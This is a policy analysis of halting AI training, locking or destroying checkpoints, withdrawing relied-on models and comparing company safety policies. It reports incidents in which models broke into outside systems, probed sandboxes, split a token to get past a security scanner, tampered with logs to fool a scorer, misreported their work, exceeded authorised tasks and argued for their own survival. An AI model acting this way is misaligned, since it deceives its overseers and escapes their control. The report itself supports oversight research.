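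An old base model may also limit what later training can achieve. Epoch AI thinks there is probably a size below which a model can't become a strong general agent, however well a developer distils it. It also notes that models are rapidly getting better at reasoning within a single forward pass, the calculation that produces one token. This improvement doesn't seem to come from RL and may require larger models. A developer that couldn't pretrain would miss at least some of it.

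Large pretraining runs are also the easiest stage to detect from outside. They keep thousands of closely connected chips busy for months, whereas experiments are smaller and a developer can spread RL attempts over separate groups of machines. The size of a data centre doesn't reveal whether it is pretraining a model or serving customers. The power swings that Choukse and colleagues describe might help tell the two apart, since they come from many chips working in step.

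A government that wants to limit how capable AI becomes over several years has to include pretraining in any halt, because later stages will eventually need a better base model. But halting pretraining does not help if the concern is a model that already exists.

### Two models that a pretraining halt would have missed

The research model mainly responsible for the July break-in had already moved on to RL by May or June. OpenAI later found that during an RL run that contributed to this model, agents increasingly probed off-limits systems and sent each other unauthorised messages. The run rewarded some of the cheating, which may have made the model more likely to cheat in July. OpenAI believes the messaging began because the model had learned to cooperate in training where this was allowed, then did so elsewhere.

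Halting pretraining in May would have left all of this in place. If someone had noticed the bad habits, pausing the RL run might have kept them from growing stronger.

Changing the software and instructions around a model can also make it much more dangerous or much safer without any further training. In a test after the incident, ChatGPT's normal software and instructions reduced the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

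The other model is GPT‑6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. On 28 September the company said it had shelved the release (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

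The cancellation reported in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) ended only the release. OpenAI still plans to build future GPT‑6 models on the same base model, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*, a Bulgarian report based on The Wall Street Journal. The report adds that GPT‑6.1 Astra had done better than earlier models on complex tasks without human help, so the base is worth keeping. OpenAI also said its September pause in training did not affect this model.

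Reusing the base model may be the right way to fix the problem. If the deception came from RL, the developer can keep the base model and repeat RL with better tasks and scoring. But any deception that came from pretraining may carry over to the next model. OpenAI attributes part of the earlier GPT‑6 Astra's better alignment to the make-up of its pretraining data, so we can't assume that a base model is neutral.

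Shelving a model's release also doesn't show whether the company will use it internally. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. A model that falls short of that bar might still be acceptable for internal work.

### What an order has to name

Suppose a developer has a finished model that cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train, as in Epoch AI's example, and is halfway through pretraining a successor. A regulator orders the developer to stop the successor's run, and it complies that afternoon.

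The developer then moves its chips to RL on the finished model. If it increases RL tenfold every four months, it will be using 100 times as much after eight months, at a cost of $200 million. If the gains match those on OpenAI's o1 chart, the model's mathematics score will double from 33% to 66%. The real gain could be larger or smaller, since the chart covers one older model on one test. Meanwhile, the developer can post-train the successor's last checkpoint, which the order doesn't cover. Its models therefore keep improving while it obeys the order.

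The table compares this order with two broader ones. The middle column assumes that the regulator names both the finished model and the successor's checkpoints.

| What the developer does next | Order names the run | Order names the base models and everything derived from them | Order limits total computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does more RL on the finished model | Allowed | Stopped | Allowed up to the limit |
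| Post-trains the halted run's last checkpoint | Allowed | Stopped | Allowed up to the limit |
| Trains a new model on the finished model's outputs | Allowed | Stopped only if "derived" includes outputs | Allowed up to the limit |
| Runs the finished model for longer, with more tools and agents | Allowed | Stopped only if the order covers use as well as training | Limited only if inference counts |
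| Starts a different pretraining run from scratch | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed up to the limit |

An order that names base models and everything derived from them closes the most obvious gaps, but it can apply very broadly. If Kourabi and Patel are right about GPT‑4o, such an order would have covered o1, o3 and the GPT‑5 series, including products that customers relied on. The regulator would need to decide which existing services might continue while new training stops.

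The order would also have to define "derived". A developer's records should show which models started from which weights. A model's outputs are harder to trace, because they look like ordinary text and the developer may have stored them long before the order. Other companies may also have copies of the outputs, as MiniMax's use of Claude shows, and an order to one developer can't stop the others from using them.

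A limit on total computation avoids arguments about ancestry, but RL produces large gains from small amounts of computation. Suppose the regulator limits the finished model in the example to a total of $250 million. Pretraining has already used $200 million, so $50 million remains for post-training, 25 times the original amount. On the o1 chart, multiplying RL by a given factor adds about the same number of points each time, so 25 times as much would raise the score from 33% to about 56%. Cutting the planned RL by three-quarters would therefore remove less than a third of the improvement.

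A limit would have little effect unless it applied to new computation from the day of the order and was set close to zero. The regulator would then have to exempt inference for customers and check that the developer wasn't using the exempt inference for RL. It would also have to settle a question raised by Epoch AI, whether a small model's total should include the computation used to train a larger model that produced its data. If the total didn't include it, the developer could stay under the limit by distilling a large model it already has.

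The wording of a halt affects which models it covers. OpenAI paused RL for two weeks on models "intended for deployment." Read literally, that wording excluded the research model behind the July break-in, which OpenAI never meant to release.

OpenAI's August restriction on Astra was harder to avoid. It named the model and made meeting the new security requirements a condition, so starting a new run with Astra would not have got round it. OpenAI's monitoring rules are instead based on capability. They cover RL and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT‑5.6 Sol, so they apply to new models without listing them. But the developer has to measure a model's abilities to know whether the rules apply, and RL can change those abilities between tests.

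An order that combined these approaches would name the base models and their checkpoints, and cover any model that started from their weights or trained on their outputs. It would list the activities that must stop, including RL and inference with tools, and ban new pretraining runs above a certain size. Exemptions could allow existing services and safety work to continue. The safety exemption would still need limits, because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test meant to help decide which safeguards the models needed.

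## Should the checkpoints of a halted run be kept or destroyed?

A developer that halts a run can keep the checkpoints where they are and resume later, lock them so that nobody can run them without special permission, or destroy them. Locking is usually the best choice. Destroying a checkpoint permanently removes one model, along with anything investigators might have learned from it, but doesn't stop somebody from training another model with the same dangerous ability.

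| | Keep and resume later | Lock away | Destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | High, if the developer also keeps the data and code | The same, once the key holders agree | None for this model, though the developer can train a similar one |
| Theft risk | Highest, with copies on working research machines | Lower, with a few encrypted copies | None, if no copy survives |
| Value as evidence | High, unless staff delete or overwrite files | High, if investigators can get access | Only the records remain |
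| Value for safety research | Highest | Depends on who may run the model | Very little |
| Temptation to restart | Strong, because restarting is quick and cheap | Weaker, because others have to agree | Weakest, because the developer has to pay for the training again |

### How OpenAI locked up the July model

OpenAI locked away the research model that was mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, by 23 July teams had reported shutting down all work with that family of models, and the company had locked down the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference related to the model and others derived from it. It isn't clear what was still running by then. On 29 July OpenAI shut down another little-used checkpoint from the same family that the first search had missed.

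OpenAI moved the family's checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. It had good reason to change the keys, because on 19 July agents running on a different unreleased model had obtained access tokens for the service that stores OpenAI's passwords and keys. OpenAI doesn't report that anyone obtained a key to the weights. Changing the keys would stop a stolen key from decrypting the files in OpenAI's storage, but it can't protect a copy that someone has already taken along with its old key.

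The blog post *…but have the weights left the server?* argues that OpenAI should have to show that the model did not copy itself to someone else's computer. Its author doesn't think such copying is very likely, but the demand is still fair, because neither locking nor destroying files affects a copy the developer doesn't know about.

### What investigators can learn from a halted model

Much of the evidence about a misbehaving model is in its telemetry, the automatic records of what it did. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after a break-in at the company, which helped connect the two investigations. OpenAI also used saved records to trace how the model's cheating had grown during training. Neither finding required running the model.

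Records can't show what the model would have done under different instructions, or whether a proposed fix would have stopped it. Researchers have to run the model to find out. METR and Redwood Research could not run it during their investigation, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access either. While access is that restricted, the model is no more useful to researchers than a deleted one, although OpenAI can still decide to give them access.

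Records may also be unreliable. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs to get the test's scorer to accept their cheating. Investigators who have the weights can check whether the model tends to behave as the logs record.

Misbehaving models are useful for safety research too. To study how cheating spreads to other behavior, Anthropic had to train a model on environments that allowed it to cheat. A checkpoint in which a fault arose by accident may be a better guide to how such faults develop in practice. Developers should also keep a few checkpoints from different points in the run, so that researchers can compare them and see when the fault appeared.

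The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would require a company to preserve a model's weights and telemetry after an emergency order from the Secretary of Homeland Security. The company would have to do this as soon as practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then check compliance, for example through an audit or an on-site inspection. A company that broke these rules could face a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day.

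The bill does not specify how long or how securely the company must store the weights, and it makes no exception for a company that can no longer protect them. It does not mention the optimizer state, which matters for resuming training but not for investigating the model.

### Promises to delete and promises to preserve

In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to "delete model weights" if a model needed stronger security than the company could provide immediately and no temporary measure was good enough. It would first look for a temporary measure, such as storing the weights on an isolated network built only for that purpose. Anthropic expected to delete weights for this reason rarely, if ever.

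The promise covered only theft. If customers might misuse the model, Anthropic would withdraw it and could bring it back once the safeguards were ready. Anthropic would therefore have kept a dangerous model that was in secure storage.

That version of the policy applied until February 2026, when Anthropic replaced it with what it calls a comprehensive rewrite (Anthropic, 2026). The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July commits the company to maintaining or improving its existing protections, including its security controls. It adds that Anthropic can't guarantee success against attackers who keep adapting.

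But in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had released, and of every model it used significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. This promise overlapped with the promise to delete for more than three months. A model in heavy internal use that Anthropic could not secure would have fallen under both, and the newer promise made no exception for it.

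Anthropic's preservation promise would not cover many halted runs. It doesn't cover a half-trained model that staff have barely used, and Anthropic did not define "significant" use. OpenAI's July model, which only a few OpenAI researchers used, would probably not have qualified under the same wording.

Anthropic gave four reasons for keeping old models. Two are that some users value a particular model and that researchers can still learn from it. The other two concern the model itself and are more relevant to halted runs.

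One reason to keep the checkpoints is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement, especially by a model that didn't share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but used unethical ones when the test left it no other option. If a model resists being halted because it expects to be destroyed, a promise to keep its weights might make it less likely to resist. That would work only if the model knew about the promise and believed it, and behaviour in a fictional scenario is weak evidence of what a model would do in a real one.

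The other reason to keep the checkpoints, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is the welfare of the models, which might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. If they do, a developer could do something later for a stored model but not for a deleted one. Keeping the files doesn't require the developer to resume training or use the model again.

A preserved model can also stay in use. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but still offers it to paying subscribers, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company has not promised to do this for every model, because the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number.

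Storing a model without running it costs little. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, the 14-terabyte checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model would cost $280 a month to store, so saving money is a poor reason to delete it.

In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi notes that Anthropic's promise to preserve its models' weights lasts only as long as the company does, and suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights. A developer that locks away a dangerous model needs such a plan even more. If the company fails or a rival buys it, the new owner may have no interest in keeping the model locked.

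### How long destruction lasts

A developer that finds and erases every copy of a model still has the training data, the code, the RL environments and staff who know how to use them. It also keeps what it learned from its experiments, which take up far more of the research budget than final training runs do.

Deleting a model doesn't remove what other models may have already learned from it. OpenAI now plans to test the alignment of internal models that serve as teachers for distillation.

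Training a new model in the same environments can reproduce the old model's fault as well as its ability. If an environment rewarded cheating, a new model trained in it may well learn to cheat too. Deleting the old model without fixing the environment therefore leaves the cause of the problem in place.

A model's past actions can also help other models. On 19 July, agents running on another unreleased OpenAI model found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left in a software cache, and used them to regain administrator access to the package service. Deleting the first model a few days earlier would not have removed those keys and code.

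Training a replacement also gets cheaper. If the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of r each year and computing prices stay the same, then

cost after t years = original cost ÷ rᵗ

If the cost of training falls threefold each year, repeating a $300 million run would cost $100 million after one year and about $33 million after two. Stix and colleagues assume this rate for improvements in algorithms, and Anthropic uses the same figure in an example in its current policy. Epoch AI roughly estimates a five- to tenfold fall each year, but in the cost of getting a finished model to do a given task. The threefold rate is therefore the better guide to retraining, and the table includes the other rates to show how much the results depend on the rate chosen.

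| Yearly fall in cost | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | $100 million | $33 million | $11 million |
| Fivefold | $60 million | $12 million | $2.4 million |
| Tenfold | $30 million | $3 million | $0.3 million |

If AI starts to speed up AI research, the cost of retraining could fall by more than a factor of three each year. A chip shortage could slow this decline, because a developer might need less computation but pay more for each unit.

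Deletion does little to stop the original developer, which could afford the first run and can probably afford a second. It does more to stop a thief, who would otherwise get a $300 million model for the cost of stealing and running it. This benefit shrinks over time. After two years at the threefold rate, stealing the model would save only about $33 million in training costs, and other developers may have published one that is as good. A developer that can protect its checkpoints for the first couple of years therefore has less and less reason to delete them.

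A specific model is much harder to recreate than its abilities. If the run used live outside services, the developer can't repeat it exactly, and a new run may not develop the same fault. Destroying the checkpoints could therefore permanently deprive investigators of their best evidence, while removing the dangerous ability for perhaps only a few months.

### What a credible freeze needs

A freeze starts with an inventory. It should list every checkpoint, fine-tuned variant and backup from the run, along with where each file is stored and who can open it. It should also list any model trained on the halted model's outputs. OpenAI found its missing checkpoint six days after the lockdown, even though the checkpoint had at least some traffic. A copy that nobody runs would be harder to find, so the developer has to search its storage as well as its running jobs.

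For each checkpoint file, the developer can record a hash, a short code that a program calculates from the file's contents. Changing even one bit of the file produces a different hash, so an inspector who recalculates the hash months later can confirm that the developer has kept the file unaltered. Destruction is harder to verify, because an inspector can watch the developer erase the files on a list but can't rule out a copy that isn't on it.

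The developer should then delete extra copies, keeping perhaps two encrypted ones in separate places. This reduces the risk of theft without losing any evidence.

No single person should be able to open the remaining copies. In 2024 security plans that it described as non-binding, Anthropic proposed giving staff only temporary access to weights, which would require a hardware security device, a stated reason and another employee's approval. Such rules can stop a careless or dishonest employee, but not a company whose leaders have decided to restart the run. Preventing that requires someone outside the company to hold part of the key.

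The developer can use simple mathematics to divide a key among three parties so that any two can open the file but one alone cannot. Suppose the key is the number 7. The developer draws a straight line that passes through height 7 at position 0 and rises by a secret amount, say 3, at each step. The three parties receive the heights at positions 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16.

Any two of these points determine the line. The first and third parties can see that it rises by 6 over two steps, or 3 per step, so its height at position 0 must be 7. A single point could lie on countless lines with different starting heights. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that ensures one share reveals nothing about the key. The developer's security team, its board and an outside evaluator could each hold a share. The board and the evaluator could then let investigators in even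 if the security team refused, but the evaluator could not stop the other two from restarting the run. To give the evaluator a veto, the developer has to require the evaluator's share every time.

Splitting the key controls who can open the file but not what they do with it. Anyone who runs the model might copy it, so researchers should work with it on an isolated machine and erase the unlocked copy when they finish. The developer should log each use and store the logs where neither the researchers nor the model can change them. Anthropic's plans also include automatic checks on access to weights, and fake weight files that trigger an alarm when an intruder opens them.

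Finally, the developer should state in advance what would end the freeze. OpenAI decides separately for each piece of work whether to turn a model back on, and limits the model's environment, network access and prompts, with monitoring and review. These conditions govern how the model runs, but they don't specify what OpenAI must learn before running it again. In August OpenAI said it was writing clearer rules on who can approve a restart.

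Research access and further training need different conditions. Investigators might be allowed to study a checkpoint on an isolated machine to answer a specific question, while training might resume only after the developer has found the cause of the fault, repaired the environments and had an outsider check the repairs. A temporary freeze can easily become permanent if there is no date for reviewing the decision.

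The key holders also need a plan for an attack on the storage. In the two-of-three arrangement, destroying any two shares makes every encrypted copy unreadable, unless someone has kept the whole key or a decrypted copy. The developer can then delete the model in an emergency without reaching every disk.

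## Can a developer withdraw a model that its own staff rely on?

Withdrawing a model that most of the staff use every day slows their work immediately, while few people notice the loss of a research prototype that only a handful of researchers used. A developer can probably cope without its newest model as long as it keeps an older one running. Withdrawing every model at once would be much harder, and no developer has reported trying it.

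### How much of the work do models do?

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The figure counts lines that went into production and that the company can trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more, but they also counted scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure may be slightly low, because the tracing has gaps and other automatic tools produced some of the remaining lines.

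Most programmers seem to rely on AI less than this. Fortune (2026) cites a study in the journal *Science* that found AI had written about 29% of American Python functions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The two figures measure different things, so we can't compare them exactly.

Anthropic also says that in August Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Claude leads a task at AL4, where it completes most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic based its ratings on internal records, such as messages between staff. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that companies have no standard method for measuring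 this, and that using AI to rate AI's work carries risks.

OpenAI reports that by mid-August its research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. These figures are based on how long the agents run, and a day of agent work may achieve much less than a day of human work. Over six months, people had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

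All the company figures are self-reported, and none measures how much work would stop without the models. An engineer who lost Claude would write some of the code by hand and leave the rest unwritten. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes to one class of errors. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years. Without Claude, Anthropic might have left most of those errors unfixed.

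Estimates of speed are more useful here, though they disagree. In March Anthropic polled 130 research staff, whose median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) also criticised the sample size and framing of a staff survey. By August Anthropic thought AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

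A company can produce far more code without doing research twice as fast. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Suppose writing code used to take half of a project's time and now takes an eighth as long. The project still needs the other half of its original time, plus a sixteenth for the code, so it runs about 1.8 times as fast.

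This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. At Anthropic, human review of code has become one of those parts. Losing a model that writes code would therefore slow the company less than one would expect from its coding figures.

Anthropic may find it harder to measure the effect in future. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning models now score too close to the maximum for the tests to show further progress.

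### Withdrawing the newest model or all of them

When a developer withdraws its newest model, staff can go back to the one before. The loss then depends on the difference between the two models:

share of output lost = 1 − (speed with the older model ÷ speed with the newest model)

Suppose a company's newest model makes its staff 1.5 times as fast as they would be without AI, and its predecessor makes them 1.3 times as fast. Returning to the predecessor would reduce output by about 13%, because 1.3 ÷ 1.5 is about 0.87. Over ten working days, the company would lose a little more than one day's work. If it withdrew all its models, it would lose a third of its output, or more than three days' work.

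The table shows how the loss changes with the assumptions. All the numbers are illustrative, but the second row stays just below the twofold limit that Anthropic reported, and the third starts from its staff's estimate.

| Speed with newest model | Speed with older model | Loss from falling back | Loss with no model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.3 times | 13% | 33% |
| 1.9 times | 1.6 times | 16% | 47% |
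| 4 times | 3 times | 25% | 75% |

Losses on particular kinds of work can be much larger than the average. In May, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it in coding sessions, as judged by another Claude model. That was up 50 percentage points in six months. A company that had to return to a model from six months earlier might therefore lose most of its help with such tasks. A fallback only a few weeks older should do much better.

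The last column may also be too optimistic, since it assumes that staff can still work as they did before they had AI. One Anthropic employee said they hadn't written any code themselves for about five months. At OpenAI, several teams held sessions to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over this work, and one team stopped holding sessions. Researchers who suddenly lost all their models might no longer have this human help either.

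If staff who lose AI work at only 0.8 times their speed before they adopted it, a full withdrawal in the first example would cut output by 47% instead of 33%. They would presumably get faster with practice, so output would be lowest in the first few days.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of its long-horizon model

In the clearest case of a developer withdrawing a useful model from its staff, OpenAI paused a model it had built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had announced in May that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim in geometry about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, so OpenAI's researchers had good reason to keep using it.

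OpenAI gave only limited access to the model and monitored its use. OpenAI describes two incidents that its tests before internal use had not prepared it for.

In the first, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a method that worked significantly better. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the model followed the contest's instructions, which asked for results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them from posting there. This one spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one, and posted the method publicly.

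OpenAI soon closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-breaking entries cite it.

In the second incident, the model found that other systems had submitted private solutions to the problem it was working on, and tried to get them from the scoring system. A security scanner blocked the attempt because it contained an access token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when its program ran. It wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner. Each step might have looked acceptable on its own, so a safeguard that checks one action at a time could easily miss the problem.

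After incidents like these, OpenAI paused staff access to the model. It used the incidents to write new tests, then trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it if the model seems to be getting around a restriction. The user can then inspect what happened and, if it was a false alarm, let the work continue.

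OpenAI tested the monitor by recreating a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. In one missed case, the model issued a command to end every program it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran. The test was imperfect because OpenAI could not recreate the situations exactly and the model did not always repeat its misbehaviour.

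By the time OpenAI described the case on 20 July, it had restored limited access for several weeks, and it said it had seen no serious attempt to get round the safeguards since then. It made the first safeguards deliberately cautious, and later adjusted them to reduce unnecessary interruptions to staff.

OpenAI does not say when the pause began, how long it lasted or what staff used in the meantime, though they presumably went back to other models. Only some staff had access, so the loss to the company was probably small. The case shows that a developer can withdraw even a very capable model before many people depend on it, but it is weaker evidence about withdrawing a model that the whole company uses. OpenAI's September pause is closer to that situation because it covered internal inference for its most capable models, but the company has not said how much work it lost.

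### When the repair needs AI

Developers usually withdraw a model because something has gone wrong, and they increasingly use models to investigate and fix such problems. A developer that withdraws all its models loses some of the tools it needs for that work.

Monitoring is the most obvious example. OpenAI checks its models' internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. Anthropic runs about 30,000 agents at once on its most-used internal platform. Mint reports that an automated monitor checks every action before it happens. In August, the monitor blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000.

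A second system at Anthropic flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and only about 50 cases reach a person. Reviewing every flagged record by hand, at ten minutes each, would take more than 400 full-time reviewers. But if the company switched off all its agents, there would be no new actions to monitor, so losing the monitors is a bigger problem when a developer withdraws them and leaves other models running.

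Security flaws are harder to repair without AI. The agents that tested OpenAI's defences during the autumn pause found flaws that let them escape from sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet, according to The Tribune. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. The Straits Times reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but had not released a new version. Human testers might have found the same flaws, but probably more slowly.

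Models can also do some alignment research. In April Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents studied how a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured the gap between how well the weak model did on its own and how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 total hours of work, and the computing cost about $18,000. However, people chose the problem and how to score it, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

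Anthropic's computing records suggest that its safety work may depend on AI more than its other research does. In one week in July, safety work used about 6% of the computing for AI research and development, but about 12% of the AI-driven computing. If the AI-driven computing is a subset of the total for research and development, safety computing was twice as likely as the average to be AI-driven. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative. Computing is also an imperfect measure of effort, because some safety research relies mainly on people.

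A missing model can also block a repair that people have already written. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed code changes for bugs and security flaws before they can be merged. Anthropic ran the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website. If every Claude model were unavailable, Anthropic would have to either delay its repairs or merge them without this check.

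### What older models can do instead

A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by using older models for the repair. These models can search logs, review code and run known tests, and staff have had more time to learn how they fail. If the developer suspects a problem with its newest model, it shouldn't rely on that model to judge its own repair anyway.

Older models are less useful for finding out what a stronger one might do. OpenAI's earlier models did not find the sandbox weakness that the long-horizon model used. If the company had tested only with those models, it might have concluded that the sandbox was secure. Anthropic's agents were studying whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and their limited success doesn't settle the question.

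Neither The Tribune nor The Straits Times names the models OpenAI used to test its defences in the autumn. If OpenAI used the models it had paused, it must have made an exception for them, and if it used older ones, they were good enough to find serious weaknesses.

Some tests will require the withdrawn model, so the developer can keep a copy running on isolated machines for a few investigators while everyone else uses the older model. OpenAI did something similar when it tested its long-horizon model in recreations of earlier situations before restoring access. This carries some risk, because a model can also escape during a safety test, but it lets the developer study the fault without returning the model to ordinary work.

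An older model isn't necessarily a safe replacement. It might have the same problem if it learned from the same faulty training tasks or came from the same base model. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped work with both the model responsible and models derived from it. A developer therefore needs to know how the replacement is related to the model it is withdrawing.

### How to prepare

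The easiest fallback to maintain is usually a model that the developer already runs for customers. It has working safeguards and a record of use by many people. The developer can run the fallback on the chips that were running the newest model, so there is no need to keep spare machines idle. But staff may have written their tools and instructions for the newest model, so someone has to check regularly that these still work with the older one.

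The developer also needs an inventory of automated jobs that records who is responsible for each one, which model it uses, what that model can access and what would happen if the job stopped halfway. Staff can then decide in advance whether each job should switch to the older model, stop or pass to a person. With tens of thousands of agents running, asking each team for a list probably won't be enough. The developer should also check the lists against traffic records, because when OpenAI first locked down the July model, it missed a checkpoint that was still in use.

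A developer can avoid becoming too dependent on its newest model by limiting what the model may run. A new model shouldn't be the only one that can operate the monitoring system, manage passwords or carry out a halt. The developer can start with a small group of users and expand access only when a fallback can handle the same jobs.

Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model in capability research, which gives it some time to prepare a fallback in case the model is withdrawn, but safety and security work is exempt. The exemption makes sense because these teams may need the model to improve its safeguards. However, they could also become the first to depend on it, so they should have a tested fallback before other teams do.

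Rehearsals would show whether these preparations work. The developer could move one team to the older model for a day, then the whole company. At the illustrative loss of 13%, one company-wide day each quarter would reduce the quarter's output by about 0.2%. Teams that respond to emergencies should also practise for a few hours without any model, because they may have to halt everything before they know which models they can trust.

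A developer could use the same exercises to measure how much its staff rely on AI. It could choose at random which teams switch to the older model, repeat this over several weeks and compare how much work teams finish with each model. That would be better evidence than asking staff to guess how productive they would be without the newer one. The independent evaluators working with Anthropic could watch these exercises and report which jobs failed.

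## Do company safety policies require a halt before release?

Several leading developers have promised to stop training a model in certain circumstances. But the company usually decides for itself whether those circumstances have arisen, and it can rewrite the promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of 12 companies and found conditions for halting development in eight and for halting deployment in nine.

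The eight promises vary in strength. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce. Magic, which develops coding models, would also stop if its models passed certain benchmark scores before it had tests for dangerous abilities ready. NVIDIA refers only to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", which doesn't specify when a pause would be necessary.

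### Five policies compared

The table covers five developers. The Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI columns describe the policy versions METR surveyed in December 2025, which the companies may have changed since. The OpenAI column combines the company's 2025 policy with rules it added in 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover training? | Partly, with no automatic pause | Yes | Yes | Yes | It has no condition for halting training |
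| Does it cover internal deployment? | Yes, with a review before internal use | Yes, with a review before internal use | Yes, for large-scale use of models that could speed up AI research | Not separately | Not separately |
| What triggers a halt? | Anthropic's own judgement | A "Critical" ability without specified safeguards, or a serious alert that staff can't rule out | A risk the company finds unacceptable | A catastrophic risk the company can't reduce | Poor scores on two tests, which block deployment only |
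| Who decides? | Anthropic | Company leaders or, after an alert, the teams on call | An internal governance body | Meta | xAI |
| Who outside is told? | Nobody specifically, though Anthropic publishes risk reports | Nobody, under the halt rules | Nobody, under the halt rules | Nobody, under the halt rules | Nobody, under the deployment rules |
| Can the company waive it? | It has no duty to waive | Yes, leaders can accept the remaining risk | In effect, because its criteria are flexible | In effect, because it judges whether it can reduce the risk | It has no duty to halt training |

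Under OpenAI's main policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the Critical level if it could create a new route to severe harm that has no ready precedent. The framework, as quoted by METR, then requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Specifying controls is easier than having them in place, although the framework also requires safeguards during development. In August, the rule didn't lead to a complete halt for Astra, the first model that seemed to trigger it, because OpenAI continued the work that met its new security requirements.

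OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone they choose, makes the final decision. A 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the new attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it argued that the framework committed OpenAI to little, because the company didn't state how confident it had to be that its safeguards worked.

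Google DeepMind's policy implies, but does not explicitly promise, that the company will halt development if it decides that a risk is not acceptable. The policy gives examples of when a risk is acceptable for further development, such as when the company has secured the model's weights well enough.

Meta's promise is firmer. If a model appears to "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios on Meta's list, the company pauses development while it investigates. If nothing else would prevent the catastrophe, Meta doesn't resume development until it has found adequate protections. The word "uniquely" could weaken this promise, since a model might not count if a rival's model already offered the same help.

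xAI's thresholds apply to deployment. A model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and must be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. A model that failed both tests could stay in training.

### Why Anthropic dropped its automatic pause

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that the original set out levels of capability and the protections each one required. If Anthropic couldn't put the protections in place before reaching the next level, it would pause development and deployment. Under the May 2025 version, if a model in pretraining became as capable as one that needed stronger security, Anthropic would pause the run until that security was ready.

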